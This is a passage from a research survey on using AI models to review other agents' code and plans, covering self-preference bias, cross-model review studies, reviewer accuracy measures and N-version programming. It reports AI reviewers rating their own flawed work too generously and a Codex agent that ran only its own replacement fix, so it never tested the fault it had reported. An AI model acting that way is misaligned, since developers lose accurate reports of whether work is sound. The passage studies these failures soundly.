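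Weak evidence from running code made little difference in Farrag's study. Showing the reviewers how each program handled the examples in its task description lowered false rejections by 1.5 points, but the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero after he corrected the labels. He also let OpenAI's Codex agent run code. It ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so it didn't test whether the fault it had reported was real. Overall, Codex rejected 18.2% of the correct programs.

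OpenAI reports a better result from tests it ran while developing a code reviewer that it sells. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could explore the repository and run code than when it saw only the changes. They didn't separate the effects of running code and reading the rest of the repository.

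The kind of task may also matter. Solutions to contest problems often depend on one carefully built algorithm, so a rewrite can easily ruin them. Terminal-Bench tasks often have several separate requirements, and an agent can meet most of them but miss one. A critic can find the missing requirement by running the program, and a small addition can then fix it.

Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most. A reviewer can improve a draft without running code, since Claude did so with GPT-5.5's drafts. The easiest test would be to repeat GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts twice, once with permission to run code and once with a prompt that lets the reviewer approve the draft unchanged.

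### What can a plan reviewer have?

A plan reviewer can easily be kept from rewriting the plan. In the Codex loop described earlier, Codex reads the plan, returns findings and leaves the changes to Claude. The community gate that requires the critic to rewrite the plan is closer to the arrangement in which GPT-5.5 damaged Claude's work. With any tool, the prompt should allow the reviewer to approve a plan unchanged and instruct it to leave sound steps alone.

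The reviewer can get only part of the benefit of running code, because it can't run the planned change. It can still run the existing program and its tests, or try out a small piece of the plan. Guo and colleagues ask whether an independent check can answer the disputed question, and asking this works for plans too. In the rate-limit example, a check can show how many servers there are, but not who counts as a customer.

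How much a reviewer can help depends on the agent and the work. If an agent succeeds on 95% of a team's routine tasks, then to raise that success rate, a reviewer has to fix failures at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils successes. On large changes that fail half the time, it only has to fix failures at a higher rate than it spoils successes. A team that records which tasks fail could save plan review for the kinds of change its agent often gets wrong.

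The rates may be quite different for plans. Agents often depart from their plans, so an agent may ignore a good correction, or drop a bad one when the project's tests fail. Both *f* and *r* could then be lower than in code review. A bad correction could also do more damage than a bad edit to finished code if the agent builds the whole change around it.

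## Is a different model better than a fresh session of the same one?

When Codex reviews Claude's plan, it has different weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and hasn't seen Claude's conversation. The two models often also differ in capability and in the information or tools they have, such as the user's original request or permission to search the repository.

Only the difference in weights requires a model from another family. A developer can get the other differences by opening a fresh Claude session, choosing a stronger Claude model, and giving it everything Codex would have received.

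The available comparisons use finished code, tutorials and scripts, not agents' plans, and none of them separates all four differences.

### Do models go easy on their own work?

Models tend to rate their own output higher than other models' output, which is one argument for using a reviewer from another model family. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early evidence for this self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and that this ability was linked to preferring it. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity, since models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and they find their own text predictable. A 2025 study found that the preference extends to similar models, which would be a reason to distrust a fresh session too.

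But a model may rate its own answers higher because they are better. Suppose it gives its own answer 8 out of 10 and another model's answer 6. If independent judges also give 8 and 6, there is no bias, but if they give both answers 6, the model has overrated itself by 2 points. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures self-preference by comparing a model's scores for its own answers with independent judgements, rather than with the scores it gives other models' answers.

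Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems, factual questions and short Python tasks, whose answers can be checked. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without being told which model had written each answer. Much of the models' preference for their own answers was justified. On factual and coding tasks where only one of the two answers was right, the largest Qwen and Llama models were correct 81–89% of the time when they chose their own.

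The models were much worse at picking the correct answer when their own was wrong. On the coding tasks, the large models still preferred their own wrong program to a correct one in roughly 50–75% of cases. These results don't necessarily show a bias toward their own work, because a model that misunderstood the task when writing its program may misunderstand it again when judging, and would then reject the correct program no matter who wrote it. Reasoning at length before judging reduced the problem. The results may not carry over fully to plan review, since the models are older and a plan reviewer usually sees one plan instead of choosing between two.

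Khullar and colleagues kept the weights the same and changed only the conversation. A model wrote a patch for a bug from SWE-bench and rated the patch's correctness in the same response, in answer to a follow-up question, or in a new conversation where the user presented the patch. The researchers then calculated how often the model would rate a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one. Perfect ratings would score 1, and random guesses 0.5.

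GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it reviewed its own patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in answer to a follow-up question, and 0.89 when it did so in the same response that produced them. The lower scores were mostly due to GPT-5 rating its faulty patches too generously. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches, so a fresh session removed the whole disadvantage of GPT-5 reviewing its own work. However, both scores are close to the maximum, so this test couldn't have shown that either model was the better reviewer.

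Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference. The bias appeared mainly when a model judged work it had just produced, and was much weaker when the prompt presented another model's work as the judging model's own. Farrag found that seeing the conversation didn't make a reviewer miss more flaws, but that reviewer had not written the design, so the test would probably not have revealed this kind of bias. Khullar and colleagues suggest copying the transcript into a new context, which would keep the information that Farrag found useful. They tested single patches, not long agent sessions, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

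### GPT-5.4 against a fresh Claude session

An impartial reviewer can still miss a flaw because it lacks the necessary knowledge. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) tested whether a different model catches more flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces in Korean: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in all, including wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions.

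Song compared ten review setups. Claude reviewed the work in the original session, once or twice, and in fresh sessions with and without the original request. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash also reviewed it with and without the request. Each setup reviewed every piece three times, for 900 sessions in total.

Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

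F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives averages over sessions, in per cent, so the F1 column does not follow exactly from the other two.

| Reviewer | Saw the request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 28.6 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Claude, fresh session | No | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
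| Claude, original session | Yes | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 30.6 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 35.1 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude, fresh session | Yes | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Claude, original session, second review | Yes | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

GPT-5.4's lead over the fresh Claude session without the request was not statistically significant, but 30 pieces are too few to show that the two are equally good. Only Claude's second review in the original session differed significantly from that fresh session, and it was worse.

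The fresh session beat the original session by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. This result is weaker than the one from Khullar and colleagues, but Song's two sessions also differed in whether they had the request. The request didn't clearly help any reviewer. However, none of Song's error types was defined as a conflict with the request, so the experiment provides little evidence about plans that depart from what the user asked for.

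The averages don't show that the higher-scoring model differed between code and tutorials. On code, the fresh Claude session had an F1 score of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 29.8% without it. On tutorials, Claude scored 24.5%, compared with 42.1% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 40.7% without it. Song didn't test these differences for significance. A plan is a document about code, so it isn't clear which result would apply to reviewing one.

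Another model can also introduce false findings. Song classed 187 of the 1,995 false findings from GPT and Gemini as caused by the reviewer's training, and 136 of these claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. The classification was based on keywords, and nobody checked it. The same mistake could happen in plan review if Claude chooses a library released after the reviewer's training ended, because the reviewer may report that the library doesn't exist.

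### Do they find the same errors?

Two reviewers with similar scores may still be worth combining if they find different errors. Song measured overlap by dividing the number of errors that both reviewers found by the number that at least one of them found. For example, if one reviewer finds errors A, B, C and D and the other finds C, D and E, two of the five errors were found by both, so the overlap is 40%.

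In the first run, without the request, the fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found the same 35 errors, so together they found 56 + 64 − 35 = 85 different errors, and the overlap was 35 ÷ 85 = 41.2%.

That is weaker evidence of different blind spots than it seems, because much of the difference also appears between two sessions of the same model. On average, two fresh Claude sessions overlapped by 52.2% and two GPT-5.4 sessions by 59.3%, while Claude and GPT-5.4 overlapped by 46.1%. If the two models' findings had been unrelated, they would have found about 96 errors between them instead of 85, which suggests that some errors are easy for both models to find and others are hard for both (see "Which mistakes do both models make?").

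Adding GPT-5.4 still helped more than adding another Claude session. A second fresh Claude session raised the number of errors found from 56 to 64 (42.7% of the errors), while GPT-5.4's review raised it to 85 (56.7%). The 14-point difference was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.0 points.

Most of this gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being better at finding these errors. On the 29 pieces where every session worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The difference of about 4 points was not significant (−2.1 to 10.3). A team with one Claude review should probably add a GPT-5.4 review instead of another Claude review, but two GPT-5.4 reviews might do nearly as well. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

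Song also ran a small security audit in which models from three families reviewed two C libraries as an attacker, a defender or an architect. The models' findings overlapped least, at 7.5%, when they reviewed the design as architects, so a second family might add more to plan review than to code review. But nobody checked whether the findings were real, and the overlap would also be low if each model invented different problems.

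### Problems with Song's data

Song discloses several problems that affect the comparison between Claude and the other models.

- The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output, because a Claude session copied the findings into files. Song excluded one run after discovering that 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The remaining Claude records can't be verified.
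- Software decided whether a finding matched a planted error, and nobody audited its decisions. Naming the right line could be enough, even if the finding described a different problem.
- The software also compared words with a description in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English. It may therefore have given Claude too little credit in the run behind the headline comparison.
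- GPT-5.4 ran through Codex, which can read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. None of its findings mentions an answer file, but this doesn't rule out access to one.
- Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the results depend a lot on the run. Over all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude sessions found 30.0–42.7%.

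Song also excluded 14 failed sessions with the outside models, and counted a finding as false if it identified a real error that nobody had planted. A check on another benchmark, using outputs from early-2024 models, found almost no advantage for mixed pairs (0.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2).

It's plausible that two different models together catch more problems than one model run twice, as the experiment found, but the exact size of the gain isn't reliable. The experiment would be worth repeating with raw records and judges who don't know which model wrote each review.

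### Can a weaker reviewer help?

Different training alone may not make a cheap model from another family a useful reviewer. In Song's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score no higher than that of the fresh Claude session without the request. It found fewer of the planted errors, but a slightly larger share of its findings were correct. As an extra reviewer, it might therefore do little harm but also add little.

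A small model may do better if it is trained as a critic. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6 and then to favour critiques that Opus had judged correct and clear. The critic advised agents while they worked on SWE-bench Verified and didn't review their initial plans, but its advice was about strategy, such as abandoning an approach that kept failing. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent solved.

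| Agent | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 |

The trained critic helped every agent, including GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as the critic. Without training, the same critic made that agent perform worse. An untrained critic with 8 billion parameters gave almost the same advice for every problem. Of the 354 errors it reported, 330 were failures to verify the work, and it usually recommended running the test script. About a fifth of its critiques contained invented commands.

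A more capable critic helped much more. With Opus as the critic, Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of the tasks, but the cost per task rose from $0.05 to $0.28. When Opus could also suggest specific code and commands, Qwen3-32B solved 40.6%. In a sample of 50 of those tasks, 23 had patches with more than 30% copied directly from the critic. The critic was then doing part of the agent's job, so the gain isn't evidence that a second opinion helps.

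The two Qwen agents, which belong to the same family as the critic, gained 5.6 and 6.2 points, while the others gained 9.2 to 14.4. This would fit a benefit from using a critic of a different family, but the agents also differed in many other ways. For instance, GLM-4.7-Flash submitted an answer in 36.0% of its runs without a critic and in 79.2% with the trained critic, so some of its gain may have come from reminders to submit before it ran out of steps.

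All six agents were also weak; each solved at most about 22% of the tasks on its own. The results don't show that a small critic could improve a plan by Claude Opus. Nobody seems to have trained a small critic specifically to review plans.

### One developer's log

Song planted the errors, but the developer paddo searched logs of real work from 20 September to 27 October 2026 for changes that Codex, Grok or Gemini had reviewed after Claude. In 45 of the 51 reviews, the second model found at least one bug that Claude accepted as real, and in 29 it found a serious one. Codex and Grok independently found one of the serious bugs, which counted a refund twice after a payment request timed out.

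Some of the 51 reviews covered the same change. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and a single large change accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews with a serious finding. The code sometimes changed between Claude's review and the second one, so some of the bugs may not have existed when Claude reviewed it. Claude reviewed at medium effort. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo only spot-checked them.

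The log also has no comparison with a fresh Claude session, which would probably have caught some of the 44 bugs, since Song's second Claude session found errors that the first had missed. No one independent checked the findings either. Claude rejected about one in four as wrong, but it may have dismissed real bugs for the same reason it had missed them, or accepted plausible complaints about code that worked.

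paddo could settle much of this with the next 50 changes, by having a fresh Claude session and Codex review the same version of each one at similar effort. A person who couldn't see which model had produced each finding would then judge them all.

### Anthropic's all-Claude reviews

Anthropic's Claude Code team relies on votes from fresh Claude sessions and doesn't use a second model family. Claude also writes about 90% of the team's code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes several further checks. Claude runs the tests before a developer proposes a change, and a separate review looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either the bug review or the security review block the change. Software also estimates the change's risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it, although changes to some parts of the code always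 need a person's approval.

From June to September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, and the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have undone 20% more changes in total. The figures show that a team can work at this pace with reviewers from one model family. They don't show whether reviewers from another family would add anything, because Anthropic reports no such comparison. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in using its own model. The share may also have fallen because of better tests or better models.

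Claude doesn't seem to approve its own work too easily in this process. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions one change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code. The more likely weakness is a mistake that every Claude session makes. paddo points out that votes from one model are not independent. In one of his tests, Claude Opus failed the same two checks in all four attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

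Anthropic's main protection against shared mistakes is to run the code. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends tests that generate thousands of inputs automatically, partly because those inputs don't share the bias of the agent that wrote the code. A plan can't be tested this way, so if every Claude session makes the same mistake about how load balancers work, a plan based on that mistake can pass any number of Claude reviews. This makes a reviewer from another model family more attractive for plans than for code, provided it doesn't make the same mistake.

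## Can a reviewer tell sound work from flawed work?

An approval is informative only if the reviewer rejects flawed work more often than sound work. A reviewer that rejects 60% of all plans at random will catch about 60% of the flawed ones, so a 60% catch rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer can tell flawed plans from sound ones.

Youden's J, a measure originally used for medical tests, takes both kinds of work into account:

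J = share of flawed work rejected + share of sound work accepted − 1

A perfect reviewer has a J of 1. A reviewer that approves everything, rejects everything or decides at random has a J of 0.

Suppose 20 of 100 plans are flawed, and a reviewer rejects 60% of the flawed plans and accepts 50% of the sound ones. Its J is 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.10. It rejects 12 flawed plans and 40 sound ones, so 23% of the plans it rejects are flawed. It accepts 8 flawed plans and 40 sound ones, so 17% of the plans it accepts are flawed. Before the review, each plan had a 20% chance of being flawed, so neither verdict changes that chance much.

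The experiments with planted design flaws don't give a value for J, because they measured how many known flaws reviewers found, not how often reviewers would have rejected a sound design. The best evidence again comes from finished code.

### What does an unnoticed mistake do to later work?

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested agents on BOBA-Bench, a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. A model wrote each request from tests that the project's developers had added, and the agent can't see those tests. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request, and isn't told whether that code was correct.

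Each of ten models attempted every chain eight times. On average, 51% of attempts ended with code that passed all the chain's tests, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. The agent completed every request the first time and never broke earlier work in only 39% of attempts. The same agents complete about 95% of requests that start from working code. If failures were independent, that rate would make 36% of 20-request chains flawless (0.95²⁰), so a small failure rate per request is enough to explain most of the flawed attempts.

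Mistakes also made later requests harder. Cuadron and Gupta gave the agent its next request while the code still contained a mistake it hadn't noticed. Across five models, the agent failed the new request's own tests in 22–30% of cases, compared with 4–17% after correct work. Part of that gap arises because difficult requests tend to follow one another, so for three models the researchers also tried the same requests on the developers' own code.

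| Model | Failures on the developers' code | Failures after an unnoticed mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two differences are clear. Who had written the earlier code mattered much less. When that code was correct, agents did at most about 4 percentage points worse on their own code than on the developers'.

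In one chain, GPT-5.6 added three decorators, markers that turn a function into a command, and each worked alone. The next request was to let programmers use all three on the same function. Working in a new conversation, GPT-5.6 looked through the project's history, decided that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and redesigned the decorators. The new version passed all 41 application tests that GPT-5.6 could see, but two of the decorators no longer worked alone. If GPT-5.6 had put its assumption about the earlier contract in a plan, a reviewer could have challenged it before any code changed.

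The agents' own tests rarely prevented such mistakes. Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing test run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests for that request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

### Ten models as reviewers

Cuadron and Gupta then tested whether another model could provide the missing check. They collected 109 flawed implementations by each of the ten models and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written them. The reviewer worked in a fresh environment, where it could write and run tests and make up to 60 model calls, but it had no access to the hidden tests. It could accept the code, reject it or abstain.

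| Reviewer | Flawed code accepted | Sound code rejected | J | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |
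| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 | 8.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 | 3.7% |

The last column gives the share of pairs in which the reviewer rejected the flawed version and accepted the sound one. Some reviews ended without a decision, which lowers J.

The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of the flawed code. The GPT models rejected much more of it, but they also rejected 41–58% of the sound code. GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of the flawed code and 58% of the sound code, so its verdicts were almost unrelated to whether the code worked.

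Even when J is low, a reviewer's rejections can be more informative than its approvals. If Opus 5.5 had the same error rates on 100 plans, 20 of them flawed, it would reject about five flawed plans and six sound ones. Roughly 42% of the plans it rejected would be flawed, about twice the starting rate, compared with 17% of the plans it approved. A developer should therefore look into a rejection from a lenient reviewer like this one, but its approval is almost no evidence that a plan is sound.

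A reviewer may have been unable to recognise some of the flaws. An implementation also counted as flawed if it broke behaviour from an earlier request, which the reviewer may not have seen described. Breaking earlier behaviour was the only problem in 24% of failures in the main experiment. A model that re-examined disputed failures concluded that in 17% of all failures, a hidden test was stricter than the request or contradicted it. If these problems made 40% of the flawed implementations look sound, Opus 5.5's J on the remaining 60% would be 0.15 ÷ 0.6 = 0.25, which is still low.

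### Does another model judge better, or just more strictly?

The GPT reviewers accepted their own code much more often than other models' code, even though they weren't told which code was theirs. Each accepted 68–82% of its own flawed implementations, compared with 37–52% of the other models'. Each rejected 14–34% of its own sound implementations, compared with 45–61% of the others'. Opus 5.5 showed a smaller difference, accepting 91% of its own flawed code and 75% of other models'.

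The GPT models became stricter when reviewing other models' code, which supports using cross-model review to catch flaws. But their strictness increased almost as much for sound code as for flawed code, so they were hardly better at telling the two apart. If a team switches from Claude reviewing Claude to GPT reviewing Claude and sees many more rejections, it can't know whether the new reviewer is more perceptive without also counting how much sound work that reviewer rejects.

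### Why didn't running tests help?

The reviewers ran working tests on the code in 94–98% of reviews, but their verdicts were about as inaccurate in those reviews as overall. Even Opus 5.5 wrote tests that failed the flawed version and passed the sound one in only 12.8% of pairs, compared with 1.8–8.2% for the other models.

A reviewer's tests are only as good as its understanding of what the code should do. In a separate check, four models wrote tests from the request alone, and the developers' correct code passed only 30–56% of their test suites. The other suites were too strict, tested something the request did not require, or failed to run. If a reviewer misunderstands the request, running the code can make a wrong verdict look better supported.

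### One true message, and some false ones

An accurate check helped much more, even when it gave no details. After each failed request except the last, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that external verification had failed, and let it attempt one repair. The share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59% on average, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which the agent broke earlier work by 3 to 9 points.

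The message was more effective when it named the failing tests. In a version of the experiment where the agent kept its conversation, GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its mistakes after the bare message and 46% when the message also included the test names. It took about three rounds of the bare message to repair as many. The figures for Kimi K3 were similar.

The researchers also tested the effect of false warnings. On 100 chains, they used a checker that caught every real failure but also rejected some correct submissions at random. The table shows the percentage of chains completed.

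| Agent | No checker | No false alarms | 10% of correct work rejected | 30% rejected | 50% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 64 | 64 | 61 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 | 44 | 60 | 58 | 46 | 47 |

Occasional false alarms did little harm. The agent nearly always changed something in response, but its code still passed about 98% of the time. Frequent false alarms wasted effort. At the 50% rate, responding to them took about a third of all model calls.

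These results shouldn't reassure a team that relies on a model's verdict. The checker that rejected half of all correct work still caught every failure, so its J was 0.5, more than three times that of the best reviewer. A false alarm that tells the agent what to change could also do more harm than this checker's false alarms, which didn't identify a specific fault.

### Why do reviewers reject correct code?

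In March 2026, Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* drew attention to false rejections. They gave five models more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. They asked for only a yes or no in one prompt, added a request for an explanation in a second, and added a request for a fix to any rejected program in a third.

Prompts that asked for more made the models reject more correct code. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs with the simplest prompt and 73.2% with the full prompt. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, false rejections rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, while false approvals fell only from 11.5% to 7.9%. J therefore fell from about 0.47 to 0.31, so the reviewers were less accurate overall with the full prompt.

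Jin and Chen classified the reasons for 4,190 false rejections. In 48.2%, the model claimed the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show it. In 14.1%, it invented a requirement, and in 11.7%, it misread a real one. Complaints about style and speed were much rarer.

Many of these rejections may have been right. Farrag's code-review experiment, described earlier, repeated this study with six newer models. He found that one benchmark's tests had never run, and that 79 programs that passed his first check of the labels contained real defects. With corrected labels, asking for a bare verdict instead of using the full prompt lowered false rejections from the 5.9% mentioned earlier to 3.7%, and the reviewers approved only about 1% of the buggy programs with either prompt. Their J was roughly 0.95 with the bare verdict and 0.93 with the full prompt. Better labels explain only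 part of the difference between the studies, because even with the original labels and scoring, the newer models rejected only 20.3% of the supposedly correct programs under the full prompt.

Even a reviewer this accurate raises many false alarms when flaws are rare. If 10 of 100 programs are buggy, the reviewer with the full prompt catches 9.9 of them on average and rejects 5.3 correct ones, so more than a third of its rejections are wrong.

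### Do hardware reviewers make the same mistakes?

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found the same tendency in reviews of hardware designs. The benchmark has 114 pairs of circuit designs in Verilog, a language for describing digital hardware. In each pair, one design passes its simulation and the other fails. Most of the faulty designs contain real mistakes made by code-writing models. Twelve reviewers saw one design at a time with its specification, and none could run a simulation.

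Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. The table shows some of the results, with J calculated from Mahmud's error rates.

| Reviewer | Faulty designs accepted | Correct designs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 0.68 |
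| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 0.33 |

The reviewers misapplied rules of the language, invented requirements about timing or coding conventions, and objected to newer constructs that are perfectly legal.

A correct rejection can also rest on a false claim. Llama labelled 74% of the faulty designs as buggy but identified the actual fault in only 41%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a design with a faulty reset, but their reviews listed valid syntax as the error and never mentioned the reset. A coding agent that followed those reviews would have changed the syntax and left the fault in place. Across all models, however, 94% of correct rejections identified the real defect.

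### Which prompt changes helped?

Asking for the reason before the verdict helped most in Mahmud's tests. Three models that normally gave short answers became 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate when told to trace the design step by step before deciding, mainly because they rejected fewer correct designs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Accuracy changed little for models that already reasoned at length.

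Whether the reason came before or after the verdict mattered more than the instruction to reason carefully. Putting the reason first, with no other change, raised the three models' accuracy by 8 points on average. Asking for a careful trace after the verdict made the answers three times as long and lowered accuracy by about a point. Even when the prompt asked for only a short reason after the verdict, Gemma 4 once called a design correct, worked through the logic, and then explained that it was buggy.

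This may be why explanations didn't help in Jin and Chen's study, where the model had to answer yes or no before explaining. The model had read the whole prompt before it answered, so the request for a fix could still make it look for something to fix. The Codex loop described earlier uses a better order, with the APPROVED or REVISE verdict at the end.

Jin and Chen reduced false rejections by running the reviewer's proposed fix. Their software tests the original program and the fixed version, and overturns the rejection if both pass and behave the same way, or if only the original passes. On the three benchmarks, this cut the average false rejection rate from 51–69% to 16–29% but slightly increased false approvals. In Farrag's replication, the check worked equally well using only the examples printed in the task description, which a reviewer would normally have.

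Asking the same model repeatedly didn't help. Mahmud took a majority vote over five answers from each of three models, and accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. In 93–94% of cases, all five answers agreed, including when they were wrong.

### Why are the results so different?

Recent models had a J of about 0.95 on short functions and hardware modules, but no model exceeded 0.15 on BOBA-Bench. A short function comes with nearly everything the reviewer needs, while BOBA-Bench required the reviewer to understand a whole project. Many of the bugs in Farrag's study were also inserted deliberately, whereas the flawed code in BOBA-Bench came from agents that had usually tested it and judged it finished, so the easy mistakes were already gone.

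Mahmud's data support part of this explanation. On 42 designs that had both a real fault and an artificial one, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults and 9 of 504 artificial ones. But they still missed under 6% of the real faults, so the size of the project and the incomplete description of what it should do probably matter more.

### How can a poor judge improve the work?

These low scores are compatible with the earlier finding that a critic with a sandbox helped agents complete more tasks. The critic only had to find some real problems, not judge the whole work correctly, and the agent could check each reported problem by running the code.

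Even GPT-6 Astra's nearly random verdicts could help, according to a rough calculation. Of 100 finished changes, 20 of them flawed, it would reject about 12 flawed ones and 47 sound ones. Suppose the agent repairs 40% of the rejected flawed changes and breaks 1.5% of the rejected sound ones, roughly as GPT-6 Astra did after true and false alarms in BOBA-Bench. Review would then fix about five changes and break about one.

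Much of that gain would come from making the agent recheck its work. This fits the earlier experiment, in which agents' scores rose by about 6 points when software falsely reported a failed check. The same reviewer would work very badly as a gate, because it would hold back 47 of the 80 sound changes and let through 8 of the 20 flawed ones.

### What does this mean for plans?

None of these studies measured J for plans. A typical plan is probably closer to BOBA-Bench than to a short function, because it concerns a whole project, the request is often incomplete, and the agent has already missed any flaws in it. But a plan is short, and a reviewer can check some of its claims by opening a single file.

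False alarms are probably more harmful for plans than for code, because a plan has no tests that could reveal a bad correction. BOBA-Bench's finding that 98% of false alarms did no harm may therefore not hold for plans.

Judging a plan review by its individual findings is safer than judging it by its verdict. The agent can check a finding that quotes the requirement, points to a file and describes a sequence of events that would lead to a failure. A reviewer that objects only to the plan's logic, as in nearly half of the false rejections that Jin and Chen classified, should have to supply those specifics or withdraw the objection.

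A team can estimate J for its own reviewer from old plans, including some that led to working changes and some that failed because of a mistake in the plan. It also needs the repository as it was when each plan was written. With 50 plans of each kind, the margin of error is about ±0.2. That is enough to distinguish a reviewer with a J of 0.5 from one that is guessing, but not to choose between two mediocre reviewers.

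## Which mistakes do both models make?

A reviewer from another model family can't catch a flaw if it makes the same mistake as the agent. Engineers ran into this problem decades before language models, when they tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program.

### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. Algirdas Avizienis, who proposed the method with Liming Chen, assumed that independent teams would rarely make errors at the same point. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. Engineers applied the same idea with pairs of programs in the flap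 controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling, where the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

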